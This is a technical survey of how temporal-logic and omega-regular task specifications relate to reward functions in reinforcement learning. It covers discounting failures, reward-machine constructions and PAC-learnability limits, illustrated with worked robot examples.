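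Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to the temporal axiom and suggest enlarging the state. That repairs the example, but the variance penalty also violates the independence axiom. A certain return of 2 scores higher than a certain return of 1, but when each is mixed half-and-half with a return of 0, the scores become 1 − 3 = −2 and 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which reverses the order. No utility function over trajectories can therefore reproduce the penalty in general, however much the agent remembers.

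### Tasks about what could happen

The last class in Skalse and Abate's paper is what they call modal tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what actually happens. Their main example is "you should always be able to return to the start". The agent must avoid states from which it couldn't return, but it never has to go back.

Suppose the robot goes from the corridor into a storeroom and stays there. In one building the storeroom door opens from the inside, and in another it locks behind the robot. The trajectory is the same in both buildings, so any trajectory utility gives it the same value. But the robot has broken the rule only in the building with the lock. The buildings differ in P, which the trajectory does not record. LTL cannot express the rule either, because its formulas are true or false of a single trajectory. Branching-time logics such as computation tree logic can express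 it, because they can refer to all possible continuations.

Skalse and Abate define a modal reward as a function of the state, the action and the transition function P. For any one P, an ordinary reward can replace it. For example, if the task is to avoid states with no way back, the designer can work out which states those are under P and penalise them. But no single ordinary reward can replace it for every P, unless the modal reward's dependence on P does not affect how policies are ranked. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, so the result's interest depends on the tasks it covers.

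There is a decent case for having these tasks. An agent trained in a simulator to avoid unsafe states may pass close to them, which is dangerous if the simulator underestimates the chance of an accident. An agent trained to avoid states from which it could *quickly* reach an unsafe one has a margin for error.

Skalse and Abate sketch a way to train such an agent. It would learn a second set of values for how fast it could reach danger if it tried, and subtract these from its ordinary reward. With predictable moves and a discount factor of 0.7 for the second set, the penalty would be 1 for a state one step from danger and 0.7⁴, about 0.24, for a state five steps away. If P changed, the agent would update the penalties by relearning these values, without any work from the designer. Skalse and Abate haven't implemented or tested the method.

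### Logic and reward machines compared

Temporal logic cannot express everything that numerical rewards can. Subramani and colleagues compare formalisms by the policy rankings they can produce. They prove that reward machines, LTL, limit-average rewards and two more formalisms can each express a task that none of the other four can.

Discounted rewards from a reward machine cannot always rank policies by their probability of satisfying a temporal-logic formula. Suppose that a robot outside an office enters with probability p at each step and otherwise waits. It satisfies F office ("eventually reach the office") with probability 1 for every p above 0, and with probability 0 if p = 0. The discounted return from any reward machine changes continuously with p, so if it is the same for every p above 0, it must be the same at p = 0 too. Therefore, no reward machine can rank all policies with p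 above 0 equally and the policy with p = 0 below them.

Suppose that three corridors each lead with certainty to a different room, and the designer likes room A best, then B, then C. Markov rewards of 2, 1 and 0 express this ranking. An LTL formula is either true or false of each of the three trajectories, so it must rank at least two of them equally.

Limit-average rewards don't depend on anything that happens only finitely often, so a robot that delivers one coffee and then parks scores no higher than one that only parks in the same place.

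Arbitrary trajectory utilities can express discounted returns, truth values and long-run averages, because each of these assigns a number to a trajectory. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of their hierarchy is tractable to optimise in general, but they don't prove it.

The results also cover only policies that depend on the current state alone. In the coffee task, the robot may cross the same corridor cell before and after fetching the coffee, and such a policy must treat both crossings alike. The ranking is then mostly among policies that do the task badly, which makes the results less relevant to an agent that can see the state of its reward machine.

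### How good the defence of Markov rewards is

Abel and colleagues defend the study of Markov rewards on the grounds that such rewards capture the immediate worth of a state of affairs, given a suitable description of it, and that rewards over arbitrary histories are probably not a reasonable target for learning. Bowling and colleagues add that the designer's description may include a finite-state machine that the environment itself doesn't need. How far this gets depends on what the reward would have to remember:

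| Objective | Memory that makes the reward Markovian |
|---|---|
| Fetch coffee, then go to the office | one yes-or-no fact |
| Turn the same way at both junctions | the first turn |
| Work and play with different discount factors | one number per objective |
| Maximise the expected square root of the return | the return so far and the current discount |
| Do the best for the worse-served floor, on average | none is enough |
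| Always be able to return to the start | none is enough |

The defence succeeds for the coffee and junction tasks. Agents can't learn from arbitrary histories, but these tasks need only a small part of the history. That objection is stronger for the square root, where the memory is a real number and the state space is no longer finite, which causes the same difficulty as counting without a limit. For the last two rows, neither a richer state, a reward machine nor an LTL formula works.

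A more radical defence is to require only that the right policy be optimal and ignore how the reward ranks the rest. Skalse and Abate note that Markov rewards can then express any task that consists of a single deterministic policy over the states. Giving a reward of 0 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other works for every P. They prefer to compare full rankings because agents in complex environments seldom find the optimal policy, so it matters how the reward ranks the suboptimal ones. That is a good reason to require the correct order among policies that are nearly right, but a weaker reason to require it among very poor ones.

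The bigger problem with the 0-and-−1 reward is that its designer must already know the right policy, which usually depends on P. The delivery robot should take the detour if the short route is slippery and can take the short route if it's dry. A reward for following one of these routes keeps the robot on that route in both the slippery building and the dry one.

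## Proofs about a single reward for every set of transition probabilities

A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities P needs a reward that comes from the task itself, not from a route already known to be best. Alur and colleagues asked when such a reward exists. Their optimality-preserving translation turns a specification φ into a single reward objective φ′ without using P. For every P, it must satisfy

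Π_opt(φ′) ⊆ Π_opt(φ),

where Π_opt(φ) is the set of policies that are optimal for φ under that P.

Alur and colleagues require only that every policy with the highest score be a good one, so the reward may give other good policies a low score. Skalse and Abate wanted the reward to reproduce an entire ranking of policies. Because Alur and colleagues require less, their proof that no reward meets the requirement is more significant.

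### Why discounting fails

Suppose that the delivery robot must eventually reach the office, and that it earns a reward of 1 on arrival, with γ = 0.9. Action A is to take a lift, which gets there at once with probability 0.8 and otherwise jams forever. Action B is to wait at a door. At each step the door lets the robot through with probability 1 − q, and with probability q the robot has to wait another step. The lift is worth 0.8. The value V of the door satisfies V = (1 − q) + 0.9qV, so

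V = (1 − q)/(1 − 0.9q).

| q | Average steps to get through the door | Discounted value of the door | Choice with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.91 | door |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.81 | door |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.77 | lift |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.53 | lift |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.09 | lift |

The choice changes at q ≈ 0.71, but for every q below 1 the door eventually opens with probability 1, so it has the higher satisfaction probability.

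Raising γ to 0.99 only moves the flip to q ≈ 0.96. A penalty for a jammed lift can remove the flip, but the penalty needed depends on how reliable the lift is. If the lift works 80% of the time, a penalty of 4 makes it worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, and the robot chooses the door for every q below 1. With the same penalty, a lift that works 99% of the time is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.95, and the robot takes it once q exceeds about 0.34.

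Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward avoids this problem, even for the task "eventually reach b". Their proof uses a four-state environment with much the same choice:

1. Take the P under which the lift never jams and the door never opens. Only the lift reaches the office, so the reward must favour it by some margin ε.
2. Scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Everything after step t is then worth at most γᵗ/(1 − γ), which is below ε/2 for a large enough t. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, 51 steps are enough.
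3. Now give the door a chance of opening so small that it almost certainly stays shut for those t steps. This barely changes the discounted value of waiting, but the door now opens eventually with probability 1.
4. Give the lift a tiny chance of jamming. This barely changes its value either, so the reward still favours the lift, although only the door now satisfies the formula with probability 1.

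As Alur and colleagues point out, the argument covers rewards that depend on the whole history, and a small change extends it to safety tasks ("never touch b"). Adding memory to a reward is therefore not always enough to make it work for every P. In the slip example, one bit of memory was enough for every slip probability, but only because the wrong action could never succeed.

The proof requires bounded rewards. A reward of 1/γᵗ for first arriving at step t would cancel the discount, but it grows without limit, and a reward machine with finitely many states can't produce it.

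The proof also needs γ to be below 1. With no discounting, which the axioms of Bowling and colleagues allow, a reward of 1 on first arrival works for every P, but learning becomes difficult. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, note that undiscounted Q-learning can get stuck on wrong values. If all estimates start at 1, a robot going round in circles updates each estimate towards the next one, which is also 1, so the estimates stay at 1 even though the robot is making no progress.

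### Averaging over the long run

Limit-average rewards remove the impatience without this flaw in the objective. For "eventually reach b", Alur and colleagues give a two-state machine whose reward is 0 per step until b happens and 1 per step from then on. A trajectory that reaches b has a long-run average of 1, however late b happens, and any other trajectory has an average of 0. The expected average is therefore the satisfaction probability under every P. For a safety task, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until a violation and 0 afterwards.

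With this reward, the lift scores 0.8 and the door scores 1 for every q below 1. The same idea works for the coffee task. If the reward machine gives 1 per step forever after a safe delivery, the safer detour scores 0.99 and the short route 0.95. A one-time reward for the delivery wouldn't change the long-run average, but the machine's state records the delivery, so the reward can continue at every later step. Neither this reward nor the formula favours faster delivery.

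Both machines read only labels, so they can be reused in different buildings. Alur and colleagues prove that no such machine exists for G F b, which means "b happens infinitely often".

For example, suppose a robot must keep returning to a gate, and the machine gives a reward of 1 at each step the robot is there. One action keeps the robot at the gate forever with probability 0.5 and leads to a dead end otherwise. Another puts it on a circuit that passes the gate every 100 steps. The circuit satisfies the formula with certainty, but its average reward is 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the first action. A machine with 100 states could keep giving the reward for 99 steps after each visit, which would raise the circuit's average to 1. But a circuit of 10,000 steps would then average 0.01.

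The general proof shows that any finite machine has this weakness. The machine must give a higher average reward when b always holds than when b never holds, or it would fail in an environment where those are the only two possible futures. But if b holds rarely enough, the average reward comes as close as desired to its value when b never holds. A gamble on b always holding then has a higher expected average reward than a certainty of b holding rarely.

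This proof assumes that the designer chooses the machine from the formula alone. It leaves open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could do better.

### Automata for tasks that never end

Meanwhile, other researchers were converting LTL formulas into rewards differently, starting from automata for infinite sequences. A Büchi automaton accepts a sequence if it visits at least one of its accepting states infinitely often while reading that sequence. For G F gate, two states are enough, an accepting state for "at the gate" and another for "elsewhere".

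A deterministic Büchi automaton can't check some LTL formulas, such as F G upright, which requires a pendulum to become upright and stay upright forever. When the final upright stretch begins, nothing distinguishes it from earlier stretches that ended in a fall. A Rabin automaton can check this formula because it uses pairs of sets of states. It accepts if, for at least one pair, it visits one set infinitely often and the other only finitely often. For F G upright, this means visiting "upright" infinitely often and "fallen" only finitely often.

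A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton handles the same formula by guessing, at some point, that the pendulum will never fall again. From then on it is deterministic. In the method of Bozkurt and colleagues, the agent makes this guess by taking an extra action that changes the automaton's state but not the environment's. An agent that guesses too early fails that episode but can guess differently in the next. Limit-deterministic automata are still in use, for example in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026).

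Earlier rewards were based on Rabin automata, and *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) describes a small environment in which they fail. A robot starts in one corner of a 2 × 2 grid. The opposite corner is a trap, and the robot must settle permanently in one of the other two cells. Each move takes it to a neighbouring cell at random, so moving once and then resting always succeeds. But the two safe cells belong to different Rabin pairs, and the designer must choose one pair to reward. If the robot lands in the unrewarded cell, it moves on and risks the trap. With equal chances for each neighbour, it reaches the rewarded cell only two times in three.

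Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, use limit-deterministic Büchi automata instead, partly because their acceptance condition is simpler. The reward rule, which *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) states most clearly, keeps a list of the accepting sets the agent still has to visit. The agent earns a positive reward for entering a set on the list and 0 otherwise. Suppose a patrol must keep returning to both a gate and a dock. An agent that reaches the gate first earns one reward there and must then reach the dock to earn another, after which the list resets, so it can't keep collecting rewards by staying at the gate. The list dates from *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

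If there is only one accepting set, however, every visit earns a reward, so frequency matters again. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per visit, a 50% chance of a permanent post at the gate has an expected return of 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. A circuit that certainly passes the gate every ten steps has a return of about 10.5. Raising γ doesn't help, because the ratio between the two returns approaches five to one. Hasanbeig and colleagues say they prove that maximising their reward is asymptotically equivalent to maximising the satisfaction probability in finite environments. But Alur and colleagues, citing Hahn and colleagues, say that a fixed reward for accepting states does not always preserve optimality when γ is below 1, and the gate example supports them.

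### Parameters that depend on the unknown probabilities

Hahn and colleagues make frequency irrelevant by adding a terminal state, the sink. Whenever the automaton takes an accepting transition, the agent goes to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is just below 1, and otherwise carries on as before. The new objective is to reach the sink. The designer doesn't need to know P for this, because a program wrapped around the simulator can make the random choice.

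A trajectory with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1, however far apart they are. At the gate, the circuit now scores 1 and the gamble 0.5, which are the correct values. The remaining error comes from trajectories with only finitely many accepting transitions. A trajectory with k of them fails the task but still reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζᵏ.

Suppose that on a hazardous circuit the robot passes the gate once per lap and then falls down a stairwell with probability d. It is certain to fall eventually, so this route satisfies G F gate with probability 0. But its chance of reaching the sink first is

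(1 − ζ)/(1 − ζ + ζd).

The alternative is a door that leads to a safe circuit with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a dead end. Choosing this door scores 0.5 for every ζ.

| Chance of falling per lap, d | Score of the hazardous circuit with ζ = 0.99 | ζ needed to rank the safer option first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | above 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.503 | above 0.9901 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | above 0.9990 |
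| 0.0001 | 0.99 | above 0.9999 |

No single ζ works for every d above 0, although each such d has some ζ that works. A designer who chooses ζ = 0.99 gets the right behaviour if the robot falls once in ten laps and the wrong behaviour if it falls once in a thousand.

The main theorem of Hahn and colleagues has the same form. For each environment, every ζ above some threshold gives an optimal policy. In the proof, they choose a threshold ζ′ such that (1 − ζ′)f < δ, where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before the agent settles into its final pattern, and δ is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. Both f and δ depend on P. In the table, f is 1/d and δ is 0.5.

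The dependence on P matters only when no policy satisfies the specification with probability 1. If one does, every ζ between 0 and 1 gives an optimal policy. For example, if the door always led to the safe circuit, the door would score 1, and the hazardous circuit would score less for any d above 0.

Even then, a low ζ can mislead a learning algorithm. In one experiment, an agent chose between two chains of states. One had accepting transitions along the way but ended in a rejecting loop, while the other had them only in its final loop and always succeeded. At low ζ, Q-learning rated the two chains about equally. Its estimate for the failing chain reached the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. But at that setting the agent makes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it reaches the sink. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues,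 2020) acknowledges that the rewards come very late and require long episodes, and proposes a reshaped version that gives rewards earlier.

Bozkurt and colleagues avoid the sink by using two discount factors. In accepting states the agent earns 1 − γ_B and discounts the future by γ_B. In other states it earns nothing and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1. If the agent always stayed in accepting states, its discounted rewards would add up to 1. With n other states between visits to accepting states, the return is (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_Bγⁿ). As γ and γ_B approach 1, with γ approaching much faster, the value of every policy tends to its satisfaction probability.

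Bozkurt and colleagues set γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments. A robot that passes the gate every ten steps then has a return of about 0.99, close to the correct value of 1. If it passes every thousand steps, its return is about 0.50, so this policy ranks below one with a 60% chance of staying at the gate permanently. The length of a circuit often depends on P, since a robot that slips more takes longer to complete one. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a sufficient γ exists for each environment, but their proof derives it from the smallest difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies, which nobody knows in advance.

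*Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) likewise guarantees an optimal policy only when the discount factor is "sufficiently close to one". In practice, people choose a large default value, as Alur and colleagues note of Hahn's method. This often works, but whether the designer's choice is large enough depends on P, as with the penalty for bad states.

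### A machine that works for every P

In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) proved that every omega-regular objective has an optimality-preserving translation into a limit-average reward machine. This settled the question that Alur and colleagues had left open about machines built for particular states and actions. The translation does not require any parameter to be close enough to 1.

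They first show that the memory is necessary. A car can stay on the road (action a) or drive to a petrol station and back (action b), and the task is to visit the station exactly once. Any policy that succeeds ends up repeating a forever, so its long-run average reward is whatever a Markov reward gives for a. A car that never visits the station gets the same average, so if the successful policies are optimal, never visiting is optimal too. Knowing P doesn't help, because the car's moves are entirely predictable.

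A machine with three states, for zero, one and more than one visit, solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 per step only in the one-visit state. For tasks that recur forever, the weakness of Markov rewards may not show under a fixed P, so Le and colleagues use a family of environments. As in the gate example, a policy that succeeds rarely but with certainty earns less reward than one that succeeds often but without certainty.

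The general construction runs a Rabin automaton alongside the environment and identifies the *end components* of the product. An end component is a set of product states, with certain permitted actions in each, that lets the agent stay inside forever and reach any state in the set from any other. Whatever policy the agent follows, with probability 1 it eventually stays in some end component and visits every state in it infinitely often. An end component is accepting if, for some pair of sets in the Rabin condition, it contains at least one state from the set that must be visited infinitely often and none from the set that must be visited only finitely often.

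A reward of 1 per step in every accepting component can give the maximum reward to behaviour that fails the objective. Suppose a robot in a yard can either wait there or go to the gate and back, and must visit the gate infinitely often. The yard and gate together form an accepting component, so a robot that waits in the yard forever would receive the maximum reward without ever visiting the gate.

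Le and colleagues solve this by using *simple* accepting components, which permit only one action in each state. Every accepting component contains a simple one, which an algorithm can find by removing surplus actions. In the example, this leaves "go to the gate" as the only permitted action in the yard. The reward machine then works as follows:

1. It tracks the state of the Rabin automaton.
2. It pays 1 for each step the agent spends in a simple accepting component from a fixed list, and 0 elsewhere.
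3. If the agent takes any other action while in such a component, the machine pays 0 forever.

The machine gives reward for following a route that keeps returning to the gate, not for the visits, so a circuit of 10,000 steps has the same average reward as a circuit of ten.

A trajectory's average reward is always 0 or 1. If it is 1, the agent has stayed in a simple accepting component and so, with probability 1, has satisfied the specification. No policy's expected reward can therefore exceed its satisfaction probability. To prove the other direction, Le and colleagues modify any policy so that the agent follows the permitted actions once it enters a listed component. The modified policy's expected reward is at least the original policy's satisfaction probability. The maximum expected reward therefore equals the maximum satisfaction probability, and any policy that attains the first also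 attains the second.

Which sets are end components depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. Raising a slip probability from 0.1 to 0.12 leaves the list of end components unchanged, so the same machine still works, but raising it from 0 to 0.001 can change the list, because the agent may now slip out of a component that used to be closed.

Le and colleagues cover that case by having the machine record every transition the agent has made since the start of the run. The machine computes the simple accepting components as if these were the only possible transitions. At first there are none, so it gives no reward. It starts giving reward once the agent has completed a loop that satisfies the specification. If the agent then takes an action other than the permitted one and the resulting transition is already recorded, the rewards stop until the agent makes a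 new transition.

The machine can reward a route for a while even though the route will eventually fail. If a robot's circuit passes a stairwell and the robot has a 0.001 chance of falling on each lap, the circuit looks closed until the first fall, which takes about a thousand laps on average. But if a possible transition leads out of a component, an agent that stays on the permitted actions will eventually make that transition with probability 1. The machine then adds the transition to its record, and the earlier rewards don't affect the long-run average.

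This is consistent with the impossibility result for G F b, which concerns machines that read only labels, because this machine reads states and actions. A designer can therefore keep it when P changes in the same building but needs a new one for a different floor plan. The formula stays the same, and an algorithm can derive the new machine from it.

If the possible transitions are known, the machine needs only about as many states as the Rabin automaton, and Le and colleagues give a version that an algorithm can construct in polynomial time. If they are unknown, the number of machine states grows exponentially with the number of conceivable transitions. Two environment states, two actions and a three-state automaton already give 24 conceivable transitions in the product, and therefore 2²⁴ possible records. With the automaton's state and the reward status included, the machine has about 100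 million states. Most of them would never occur in a given run, but for a grid of 100 cells no learner could keep a separate value for each state.

A more recent paper, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), considers tasks that continue indefinitely, in environments where P is unknown but the agent can get from any state to any other. It also seeks a reward machine whose optimal average-reward policy maximises the satisfaction probability. The restriction on environments excludes the stairwells and jammed lifts that caused the hardest trade-offs in the examples above, because a single mistake there is permanent.

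## Proofs about learning temporal objectives from samples

The reward machine in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* has the right optimal policies for all transition probabilities P, but an agent must find one of those policies while learning about P only from sampled transitions. For many temporal objectives, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough, because the best policy can depend on whether a probability is exactly 1 or only very close to 1.

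### Why a clear objective can have a fragile policy

In Littman and colleagues' task "stay in the good state forever", an action that never slips satisfies the objective with probability 1, while one that keeps the agent there with probability 0.999 per step satisfies it with probability 0. But 1,000 trials of the second action show no slip about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). More trials make it easier to distinguish 0.999 from 1, but no fixed number is enough for every probability below 1. At 0.9999, for example, 1,000 trials show no slip about 90% of the time.

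Alur and colleagues call the missing property robustness. A specification is robust if, for every environment and every tolerance ε, there is a margin d above 0 such that whenever no transition probability in the agent's model is wrong by more than d, any policy that is optimal in the model is within ε of optimal in the real environment. Discounted rewards are robust by the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 1998.

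Safety specifications are not robust to small model errors. Suppose a robot must never fall, waiting on a platform is always safe, and stepping off always ends in a fall. A model with errors of 0.001 might give waiting a 0.001 chance of a fall per step, and stepping off a 0.001 chance of reaching somewhere permanently safe. In this model, the probability of never falling is 0 if the robot waits forever and 0.001 if it steps off. The robot therefore steps off and, in reality, always falls, and it would make the same choice if the errors were one in a billion.

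With a reward of 1 for each safe step and γ = 0.9, waiting is still the better choice under the same model. Waiting is worth 10 in reality and 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.999), about 9.91, in the model, while stepping off is worth about 1 in both. This robustness weakens as γ approaches 1, and limit-average rewards lack it entirely. With γ = 0.999, the error of 0.001 halves the estimated value of waiting, from 1,000 to about 500.

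A better translation into discounted rewards would not solve the problem. Alur and colleagues prove that safety specifications cannot be robustly translated into any robust objective, even if the translation adds states to the environment, as Hahn and colleagues do with their sink. The proof assumes a limit on how many steps the agent takes in the original environment for each step in the altered one. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a translation without that limit could work, but note that it might be very slow to simulate.

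### No sample budget is enough for safety

Learning algorithms are usually expected to be probably approximately correct (PAC), which means that for any ε and δ, they find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples a PAC algorithm needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on P, because an agent that doesn't know P couldn't use such a bound to decide when to stop. PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards and for rewards summed over a fixed number of steps.

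Alur and colleagues prove that none exists for safety specifications. They use a version of the definition in which the algorithm outputs a policy after every sample, and at most N of these policies may be bad, meaning worse than ε-optimal. With some round numbers, the proof goes like this:

1. A robot must never fall. It starts at post A and can move permanently to post B. In the first building, post A is perfectly safe and the robot falls from post B with a tiny probability s per step. In the second building, the two posts are swapped. If ε is below 1/2, every policy is bad in at least one building.
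2. Suppose that an algorithm guarantees, with probability 0.9, at most 1,000 bad policies. Set s = 0.00005. In either building, the first 2,001 samples then contain no fall with probability of about 0.9.
3. Samples without a fall look exactly like samples from a building where both posts are safe. The algorithm therefore has no way to adapt its policies to the building it is in.
4. Of its first 2,001 policies, at most 1,000 may be bad in the first building and at most 1,000 in the second. Both limits cannot hold at once, because each policy is bad somewhere. But the guarantee requires each limit to hold with probability at least 0.8 when the algorithm sees only safe samples, and two events that exclude each other cannot both be that likely.

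The same proof works for a larger N if s is made smaller. With small changes, it also works for "eventually reach b". Limit-average rewards can express safety, so they have no PAC algorithm either. A reward can therefore be correct for every P even though no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy for it within a known number of samples.

### Which formulas are learnable

At about the same time, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) showed in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when it is finitary, meaning that there is some number H for which the first H steps always settle whether the formula is true. "The door is shut now and at the next step" is finitary, with H = 2. "Eventually reach the office" isn't, because a robot that hasn't arrived after H steps may still arrive later. The coffee task, the patrol and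 the pendulum aren't finitary either.

Their argument also uses a pair of environments. Suppose a robot in a corridor must reach the office and can press either of two buttons. Each press of one button opens the office with probability p, and each press of the other opens a trapdoor with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In a second building the buttons are swapped. In either building, a robot that always presses the office button reaches the office with probability 1. But any policy's probabilities of reaching the office in the two buildings add up to 1, so no policy is near-optimal in both.

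Until something opens, the robot has no evidence about which building it is in, and in at least one of them its chance of learning a good policy is no better than 1/2. The chance that nothing opens in N presses is (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability of failure is therefore at least half of that in one of the buildings, and keeping it below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, this is 16 samples for p = 0.1, 1,609 for p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001, so no single N works for every p. The bound holds even if the agent can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

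Yang and colleagues extend the proof to all other non-finitary formulas by showing that each has a loop that can be repeated any finite number of times without determining whether the formula is satisfied. For "never break a decoration", the loop is to walk around without breaking anything. Repeating it forever satisfies the formula, but after any finite number of repetitions the robot can still break something. For "eventually reach the office", the loop is to stay in the corridor. Repeating it forever violates the formula, but the robot can still reach the office after any finite number of repetitions. From such a loop they construct two environments that are as hard to tell apart as the two buildings. Conversely, a finitary formula can be converted into a reward over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms already exist.

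Yang and colleagues also tested three published algorithms for LTL objectives. In a version of the two-button problem, they reduced p from 0.1 to 0.001 in five steps and counted how many samples each algorithm needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy. For the method of Bozkurt and colleagues, the number rose steeply as p fell, and the other algorithms gave similar results. Yang and colleagues call this growth exponential. However, p fell by a constant factor at each step, so growth proportional to 1/p, as in their lower bound, would also look exponential from step to step.

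Discounted rewards meet the PAC criterion here because pressing the wrong button loses little discounted reward. With γ = 0.9, p = 0.001 and a reward of 1 for reaching the office, the right button is worth only about 0.01 and the wrong one 0. A robot that presses the wrong button forever is therefore within 0.01 of optimal, although it never gets to the office. The guarantee holds, but for an objective that gives hardly any weight to what the robot cannot learn quickly.

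The impossibility proofs concern the worst case, so they don't show that learning is slow in an environment where every possible event is reasonably common. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms work well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible. This is plausible, but many safety specifications are meant to prevent rare accidents.

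### A general condition

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a sufficient condition for PAC-learnability that applies to numerical objectives as well as logical ones. They consider any objective that gives each infinite trajectory a score, and call it uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two trajectories with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. They prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable, because an agent can ignore everything after step H and solve a problem of fixed length.

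The discounted return meets the condition. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 44 steps adds less than 0.1 to the return. This also holds when rewards depend on history, so simple discounted reward machines are PAC-learnable too. The truth value of an LTL formula is always 0 or 1, so two values within 0.5 of each other must be equal. An LTL formula therefore meets the condition exactly when it is finitary. For objectives in general, the condition is sufficient but not necessary for PAC-learnability.

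Yang and colleagues also prove that an objective is PAC-learnable if a program can compute its score to any desired accuracy. The result covers limits on computation as well as on samples. Their definition requires a bound on the number of samples or computation steps, but the bound can be large, so a learnable objective may still be impractical to learn.

One of their applications is to the objective of Bozkurt and colleagues, which is PAC-learnable for any fixed pair of discount factors. The guarantee doesn't extend to the LTL formula itself, because the discount factors the formula requires depend on P.

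### Setting a deadline

The simplest way to regain a PAC guarantee is to make the task finitary, for example by requiring the robot to reach the office within 100 steps. Yang and colleagues note that expressing "a holds for 100 steps" in plain LTL takes a formula with 100 terms, but several specification languages provide shorthand for it. An LTLf task in episodes of at most 500 steps is also finitary, so the usual experimental set-up avoids the impossibility result.

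However, someone has to choose the deadline, and the best policy depends on it. If the lift works 80% of the time and the door stays shut with probability q per step, the door opens within H steps with probability 1 − qᴴ. The lift is therefore the better choice once q exceeds about 0.85 for H = 10, or about 0.98 for H = 100. If the office closes after 100 steps, switching to the lift at the second threshold is correct. If the designer chose 100 only to make learning possible, the deadline has to be retuned when the door gets slower. The agent may also need to know how many steps remain, which can multiply the number of states by up to 100.

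### Operators that expire at random

Geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in the paper with the slip example, replaces the fixed deadline with a random one for each temporal operator. At each step, the operator survives with probability μ and expires with probability 1 − μ. (The preprint uses μ for survival in some places and for expiry in others.) An "eventually" formula fails if its operator expires before the event happens, and an "always" formula succeeds if its operator expires before any violation.

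For "always g", suppose that the agent is in the good state and that its action keeps it there with probability p. Let x be its probability of success. With probability 1 − μ, the operator expires now and the agent has succeeded. With probability μ, the operator survives, and the agent must stay in the good state for another step, after which it faces the same situation. Hence

x = (1 − μ) + μpx, which gives x = (1 − μ)/(1 − μp).

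| Probability p of staying in the good state | Satisfaction probability in LTL | In geometric LTL with μ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1/0.1 = 1 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.1/0.109 ≈ 0.917 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.526 |

The result no longer drops suddenly from 1 to 0. With μ = 0.9, an error in p changes the result by at most nine times the size of the error, so an agent with a fairly good model chooses a fairly good action. Yang and colleagues (2023) include geometric LTL among the objectives they prove PAC-learnable.

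Random expiry also needs fewer states than a fixed deadline. The chance of expiry doesn't depend on how long the operator has been in force, so the agent doesn't have to count steps. The grid with the red, blue and green cells needs only 98 states, including the formula's memory, whereas a step counter for a 100-step deadline could need a hundred times as many. Moves in that grid have a 0.02 chance of going in a wrong direction, and the optimal policy avoids dangerous cells where it can.

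The drawback is that geometric LTL, like discounting, favours speed. Littman and colleagues note that its policies tend to satisfy formulas quickly, before the operators expire. In the example of the lift and the door, the probability of getting through the door before "eventually" expires is (1 − q)/(1 − μq), which is the discounted value of the door with μ in place of γ. With μ = 0.9, the agent therefore switches to the lift at q ≈ 0.71, as it did with a discounted reward.

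Safety tasks have a similar problem. Suppose a robot can stay beside a stairwell, where it falls with a small probability at each step, or cross the landing once, with a 10% risk of falling, and then be safe forever. In LTL, crossing has a satisfaction probability of 0.9 and staying has 0, however small the risk per step. In geometric LTL with μ = 0.9, crossing at once scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. Staying scores 0.917 if the risk per step is 1%, but 0.847 if it is 2%, so the robot stays at 1% and crosses at 2%. Raising μ makes the robot more patient, but at μ = 0.999 an error in p can change the result by up to 999 times the size of the error, so the robot needs a much more accurate model.

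This narrows the claim of environment independence. Geometric LTL works for every slip probability in the original slip example, but when both actions can succeed, μ has to suit the environment, much as γ does.

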